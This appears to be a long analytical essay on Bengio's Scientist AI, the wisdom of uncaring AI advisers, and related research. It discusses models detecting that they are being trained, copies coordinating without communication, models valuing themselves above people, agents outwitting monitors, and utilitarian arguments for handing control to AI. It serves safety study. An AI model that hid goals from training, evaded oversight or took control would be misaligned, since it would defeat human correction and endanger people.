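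The lack of memory may help less than it seems to. Copies of one network can coordinate without communicating if they all respond to the same type of question in the same way, as soldiers with identical orders can act together without a radio. And if goal-directed reasoning is an efficient way to make hard predictions, training might favour it even without rewarding consequences. C_bad could then be large for a reason that consequence invariance doesn't address.

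According to LawZero's *Research* page, LawZero researchers masked parts of language models' internal activity or added random noise to it while the models processed a sentence. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so a model that could recognise it might have a clue that it was being trained. This is not evidence that any model uses such a clue to protect a goal.

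Ordinary language models provide more direct evidence about how preferences arise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. No such scale can explain a model's choices if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found that larger and more capable models made more coherent choices. Some models also had disturbing preferences, such as placing more value on themselves than on some people.

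This supports Bengio's view that ordinary training gives models goals that nobody chose for them. It may also be a problem for his solution, because if greater ability makes preferences more coherent however a system learns, a superintelligent Predictor might acquire preferences too. But the models in the study had learned to imitate people, whose preferences are fairly coherent, and a more capable model should imitate them better. Contextualisation is meant to remove that source of preferences. The models' choices might also be predictions of what a helpful assistant would say, which would make them weaker evidence that the models cared about the outcomes.

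Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training two series of models on the same text, one in the usual way and the other on contextualised records with LawZero's objective. If preferences became equally coherent in both series as the models got larger, that would be strong evidence against the design. If they appeared only in the ordinary models, imitation or later training as assistants would be more likely causes.

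### Learning without experiments

A system that never acts might also fall behind one that does. Suppose two theories explain a district's empty market equally well, and a phone call to a trader would show which is right. The Predictor wouldn't make the call. Fornasiere and colleagues say it would average the two theories' predictions and have no drive to find out which was right. A system that made the call would have better data, so it could give a better answer even if the Predictor's were the best possible from the data it had.

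Bengio's reply to 80,000 Hours distinguishes between making good predictions from the available information and choosing what information to gather. A good Predictor can help with that choice by estimating how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty. The Scaffold or a human scientist could then pick an informative experiment that the guardrail didn't reject. Bengio and colleagues also allow the Scaffold to search databases or run other tools, as long as the results serve only to improve the current answer and don't train the Predictor to steer the world.

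This shows that a system could investigate without a goal-directed Predictor, but the Predictor might learn more slowly than an agent that learns by trial and error, which gets immediate feedback on its own choices. The Predictor would have to learn from records of what other systems and people did, and it couldn't learn anything new until a later round of training. Bengio expects research on continual learning, in which models update themselves as information arrives, to shorten the delay. But if the new information includes the effects of the Predictor's own answers, frequent updates could bring back the feedback that consequence invariance is meant to exclude.

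He also thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current models. It would learn causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change, and it would have to build arguments whose steps it could check separately. These advantages are plausible, but no published comparison has demonstrated them yet.

### Cost, timing and evidence so far

The guarantees apply only to a Predictor that starts from a random network, so LawZero couldn't get them by adapting an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that building a full-scale Predictor from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped to get hundreds of millions, mostly from governments. Bengio doesn't expect training to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size, because the network designs and raw text would be the same. But a company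 that used a full-sized Predictor to monitor its existing model would pay for both, roughly doubling its computing costs.

The leading companies may build far more powerful agents before anyone spends that money. Bengio therefore proposes starting with a rougher version that might serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He thinks it would need less computing power because it would specialise in predicting harm. It would also be more independent than a monitor that shares the agent's training and perhaps its hidden goals. But he accepts that a much more intelligent agent could outwit it. LawZero could probably deliver a version soonest by further training an existing model, but that version would have no mathematical guarantee.

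As of early December 2026, LawZero doesn't appear to have published an experimental test of the design. The July paper contains no experiments, and the masking study used ordinary language models. Fornasiere and colleagues say tests of individual components are under way. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at a larger scale.

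Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers would train small models (fewer than 10 billion weights) from scratch on contextualised data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, they would give a larger existing model increasing amounts of Scientist AI training and measure whether it became less deceptive without losing ability.

His team has already had trouble measuring ability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, scored lower on benchmarks after the team trained them a little further on anything at all. He suspects that the developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training might therefore mean that the method had damaged a model's judgment, or only that it had undone this fitting.

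## Wisdom, trust and reliance on uncaring advice

Suppose a developer built something like Scientist AI, and it judged facts and probabilities better than any person. People would soon want advice from it as well as forecasts. Someone in a hard situation usually seeks advice from a wise person, and many theories of wisdom say that a wise person cares about others.

### Three accounts of wisdom

*The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) describes the sociologist Monika Ardelt's model of wisdom, which has three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is a desire to know the truth and to understand what events mean, especially in people's inner lives and relationships. The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at things from different perspectives. The compassionate dimension, which Ardelt first called affective, is sympathetic and compassionate love for others.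 An indifferent forecaster would lack the compassionate dimension. If it had no preferences, it would also lack the cognitive dimension, however much it knew, because Ardelt defines that dimension as a desire.

Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*, defend a model of wisdom that combines moral aims with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The moral aims are to balance one's own interests with other people's, to pursue truth and to seek the common good. The metacognitive part includes considering context, taking several perspectives and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The model doesn't require love, so a dutiful official who felt nothing for the people she served might qualify as wise. The forecaster still wouldn't, because it has no moral aims.

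In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, such as choices between values that don't share a scale, or situations unlike anything they have met before. On their account, wise people use strategies such as rules of thumb and stories about causes, along with metacognitive strategies for finding missing information, choosing between conflicting rules and rejecting absurd results. In one example, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused it. Ron could do this well without caring about anyone. Igor Grossmann also co-wrote this account, although it doesn't make moral aims a condition of wisdom.

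Philosophers disagree in much the same way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026). Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that wise people can see when someone is hurt or frightened behind a smile, and are motivated to do the right thing. Other philosophers treat wisdom as a kind of knowledge or understanding. Robert Nozick's list of what a wise person knows includes the most important goals in life, the dangers that threaten them and how to cope with tragedy. Dennis Whitcomb has argued that even the devil Mephistopheles could be wise, because he knows which advice will ruin Faust's life and so presumably also knows which advice would make it go well.

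### What remains without the word

We can test whether a dispute is about a word by describing the case without that word. Ardelt and Whitcomb could agree that the forecaster is calibrated, considers many perspectives and has no compassion. If one then called it unwise and the other wise, they wouldn't be disagreeing about what it would do.

One of the two disagreements that would remain is whether good metacognition tends to come with concern for others. Johnson and colleagues report that people with wise metacognition are more cooperative and more oriented towards the common good, and they suggest that wise AI might be too. But this correlation in people is weak evidence about machines, which can learn perspective-taking from text.

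The other disagreement is over whether an adviser who lacks concern gives worse advice. The philosopher Robert C. Roberts (2023) thinks that practical wisdom takes more than correct classification. A wise person who recognises an injustice is also "struck by" how deplorable it is. Suppose two advisers classify every situation correctly, but only one of them is ever struck in this way. If they always say the same things, they differ in character, but the difference doesn't affect the people they advise. So Roberts's point matters for advice only if being struck changes what an adviser says.

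### True answers and a bad outcome

Suppose a woman in the district has decided to walk to the refugee camp across the border with her two children. She can take the river road, which is 40 kilometres long, or a longer road through the hills that she knows is safe. She phones an advice line that runs on the famine forecaster and asks whether the camp is still taking people, how long the river road takes on foot, and whether there is water along it. The system gives a 97% probability that the camp is still taking people, and says that the walk takes about two days and that there are two wells along the road.

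All three answers are correct, and she takes the river road. The system had also estimated a 30% chance that a militia would stop travellers there that week, and it had a record that one of the wells was too salty to drink from, but she didn't ask about either.

The system didn't volunteer the most important information it had and gave no warning when she mentioned the river road. Its answers also didn't account for how she would use them. She asked about wells to decide how much water to carry, so the answer "two wells" was true but misled her.

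She might have been safer if she had never phoned. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a well-informed speaker will mention anything that obviously matters, so they treat silence about a danger as a sign that there isn't one. Suppose she first thought there was a 20% chance that the river road was dangerous, and would have taken the hill road if she thought the chance was above 10%. If she thought the adviser would mention a real danger nine times out of ten, its silence would lower her estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If she had known that it never volunteered anything, its silence would have left her estimate at 20%, and she would have taken the hill road.

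None of this would worsen the system's Brier score, which covers only the questions people ask.

### Could instructions close the gap?

The agency could tell the system to mention any danger to life with a probability above 1%. The system would then have warned about the militia, but perhaps not about the salty well. The instruction also wouldn't cover a rule at the camp that separated teenage boys from their mothers, which she might consider just as important. The agency could keep adding rules, but Johnson and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down all the rules of thumb that wise behaviour requires. Early AI researchers tried to capture experts' knowledge in lists of rules, and those systems failed. Johnson and colleagues also point out that people leave many of their assumptions unspoken, and that an AI might not share them.

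A more general instruction might work better, such as "tell her whatever she would want to know before she sets out". The system would have to predict what matters to her and how each fact would affect her choice. It would also have to be selective, since a list of 200 possible problems could make her miss the one about the militia. It could rank facts by their value of information, putting the militia first because that warning would lead her to take the safe road, and leaving out mud if knowing about it would change nothing. A capable system could make these predictions without compassion, much as it could predict what an aid agency would consider important.

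A system that reliably followed this instruction would look much like one that cared about her. The difference might show only when the instruction changed. Suppose an official who wanted to stop people leaving told the system to mention only the dangers of the journey, without exaggerating them, and never the dangers of staying. A system that only followed instructions would do this just as skilfully, while one that cared about the woman would have a reason to object. Good instructions could therefore make an uncaring system serve her almost as well as a caring one, but her safety would then depend on whoever wrote them.

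The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer identifies a limit that applies even to a caring adviser. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses humans who serve ants to represent a superintelligence that serves people. In one scenario, the humans may only give the ants information. Conitzer gives Scientist AI as a detailed version of this approach. The humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, although some ants still die because they can't escape. The humans can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. These ants would have died even if the humans had loved them, because the humans weren't allowed to act.

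In another scenario, the humans may act, and they try to do what the ants would want if the ants understood everything that humans understand. A council decides what the ants would probably want, but its members disagree. The instruction "Tell her whatever she would want to know" could become similarly unclear if a superintelligence found a danger that no human concept fits. But people can use a great deal of advice that they don't fully understand, as when a villager who has never heard of bacteria follows advice to boil water.

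### Should people want an adviser that cares?

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, argues for AI that reasons carefully and leaves moral judgment to people. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition, and compares this to the part of AlphaGo that picks out promising moves almost at once but can't explain why they are good. A wise adviser could likewise state its conclusions easily but would find them hard to justify, so people would have to take them on trust.

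The essay therefore argues for a "Peter Singer AI" over a "Dalai Lama AI". The first, named after the utilitarian philosopher, would start from moral intuitions that most people share and work out what they imply, in steps that anyone could check. The second would offer deep insights that nobody could verify. The argument applies to early advanced systems, and the essay says that people might later hand important decisions to a wise AI if they became very confident in it.

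This is a good argument for transparency, which is different from indifference. AlphaGo cares about nobody and its intuitions are opaque, while a good doctor may care about a patient and still explain every step of a diagnosis. The argument supports separating judgment from caring in a narrower way, because an adviser with no aims of its own has no motive to slant its reasoning, and if people make the moral judgments themselves, they don't need the adviser to make them.

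The example of the woman on the river road shows that explaining a system's advice doesn't reveal what the advice omits. She could have checked the reasons for everything the system told her, but it gave her none for what it didn't mention. An explanation might also be false. Johnson and colleagues note that AI systems can invent explanations for their outputs.

A commenter on the essay described their own position as "the exact opposite". The best argument for a caring adviser is that instructions always leave something out, and an adviser that wants things to go well for someone has a reason to look for what is missing. Hursthouse's perceptive adviser, for example, might hear that the woman was frightened and ask why.

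People manage with human advisers who care very little about them. A lawyer must warn her client about a serious risk whether or not she likes him, and she could lose her licence for failing to. But penalties like this work because lawyers care about their own careers. A system with no preferences wouldn't mind losing anything, so the law would have to put the duty on the company that ran it.

Johnson and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They would align AI with wise strategies instead of the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may turn out to be wrong. One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction when an action might be harmful according to any of several conflicting norms. This would not help on the river road, where inaction meant saying nothing, unless the system also recognised that silence can do harm. They leave open whether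 someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends. That seems more likely if its wisdom consists only of strategies.

### How compassion could do harm

An adviser that cared could be dangerous in a different way. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that compassion could lead an AI developer or an AI system to risk human extinction. He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total wellbeing of sentient beings of every species.

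Hendrycks reasons that if AIs become sentient, a utilitarian has to count their wellbeing equally with humans'. AIs might also be capable of much more pleasure than people and need less energy for each unit of it. Giving AIs nearly all the world's resources would then maximise wellbeing. He cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such beings get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks a utilitarian who couldn't secure both human survival and a vast number of happy AIs would probably choose the AIs.

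Suppose keeping humans in control would certainly produce 1 unit of wellbeing, while handing control to AIs would have a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units and a 90% chance of killing everyone and producing none. Handing over control has an expected value of 100 units, so a strict utilitarian would do it. Better forecasting wouldn't prevent the disaster, because the probabilities could already be perfectly calibrated and the agent's values would still lead it to take the gamble.

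Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit AI's power, but utilitarians at an AI company release a system with their own values because they think it would govern better. He says that many people who shape AI values at the leading companies have ties to effective altruism, a movement he considers close to utilitarianism. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and ties to a movement are weak evidence that anyone would defy a public vote by releasing such a system. Hendrycks accepts that the people he has in mind may not endorse extinction.

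His argument works against maximising total wellbeing, but less clearly against compassion. Someone moved to relieve suffering has no obvious reason to kill people to create blissful AIs. But an agent that cared only about ending suffering might want to end all life that could suffer.

Under Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, how much individuals should care about each other depends on how closely they are connected. This lets a parent care more about her own child than about a stranger, as most people think she should. How it would work for an AI adviser is less clear. A system built in California might have little connection with a family in Sudan. Its closest connections might be with copies of itself, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks wants.

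An indifferent predictor wouldn't start a takeover out of compassion. But if a utilitarian developer asked it which takeover plan was most likely to succeed, and nothing restricted its answers, it would tell him.

### What people infer from intelligence

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people tend to infer good motives from intelligence, which could keep them from matching their reliance on an adviser to how much it cares. They ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people, mostly in Britain, who read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

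In one study of 695 people, some participants read that experts had rated an agent's intelligence as extremely high, and others read that experts had rated it as very low. Participants rated the highly intelligent agent as more moral, whether it was a human (Tom) or an AI (OmegaAI). The intelligence description accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by the study's other factors (partial η² = 0.11).

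Later studies separated moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad effects, and explaining why an action was wrong) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants read about an agent that began with very low intelligence and became extremely intelligent after a breakthrough. In one study they rated the agent before and after the breakthrough, and in another they said directly how much it would have changed. The table gives the effect sizes, which are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

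| Rating | OmegaAI, before and after | Tom, before and after | OmegaAI, asked directly | Tom, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The before-and-after study had 362 participants and the other had 365. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large. Participants who were asked directly expected an even larger rise in moral competence, with an effect size of 1.25 for both agents. That is reasonable, since a more capable system should understand moral norms better. The expected rise in motivation is harder to justify, because participants knew only that the agent had become better at achieving its goals. In the before-and-after study, greater intelligence made them trust OmegaAI much more but had no significant effect on their trust in Tom. Perhaps they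 found it easier to imagine bad intentions in a clever man than in a clever machine.

The results on danger were inconsistent across the nine studies, so people who trust a more intelligent AI don't necessarily consider it safe. The measure of motivation is also imperfect, because its question about fairness mentioned being unbiased and impartial, which an accurate system could be without caring about anyone. And the participants judged imaginary agents from short descriptions, so they might respond differently to a system they had used for months.

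Myers and Everett acknowledge that the inference may be roughly right for now, because more capable models tend to match human moral views better. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training. If the public came to believe that smarter AI is automatically kinder, it might stop demanding the safety training that makes the belief roughly true.

### Trusting accuracy without assuming care

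Myers and Everett draw on a 1995 model of trust, in which people trust someone because of that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. If a system can have good judgment without caring, evidence of its ability isn't evidence of its benevolence. For example, if an indifferent system would forecast as accurately as a caring one, even a perfect forecasting record shouldn't make anyone more confident that the system cares.

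People could still rely on such a system for the kinds of questions it has a record of answering well. The best AI forecasters now roughly match superforecasters, so the woman had good reason to believe the 97% figure for the camp, but not to feel reassured because the system hadn't mentioned the river road. People don't make this mistake with a thermometer, because nobody expects it to mention a storm, but they are more likely to make it with a system that talks like a well-informed friend.

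An agency could measure how often a system gives warnings, just as it measures calibration. It could write test conversations in which the system has information about a serious danger that the user hasn't asked about, and count how often the system mentions it. Suppose the system mentioned 40% of such dangers, both in the tests and outside them, and the agency published that figure. The woman could then have interpreted the system's silence correctly. Her estimate of the danger on the river road would have fallen only from 20% to 13%, and she would have taken the road through the hills.
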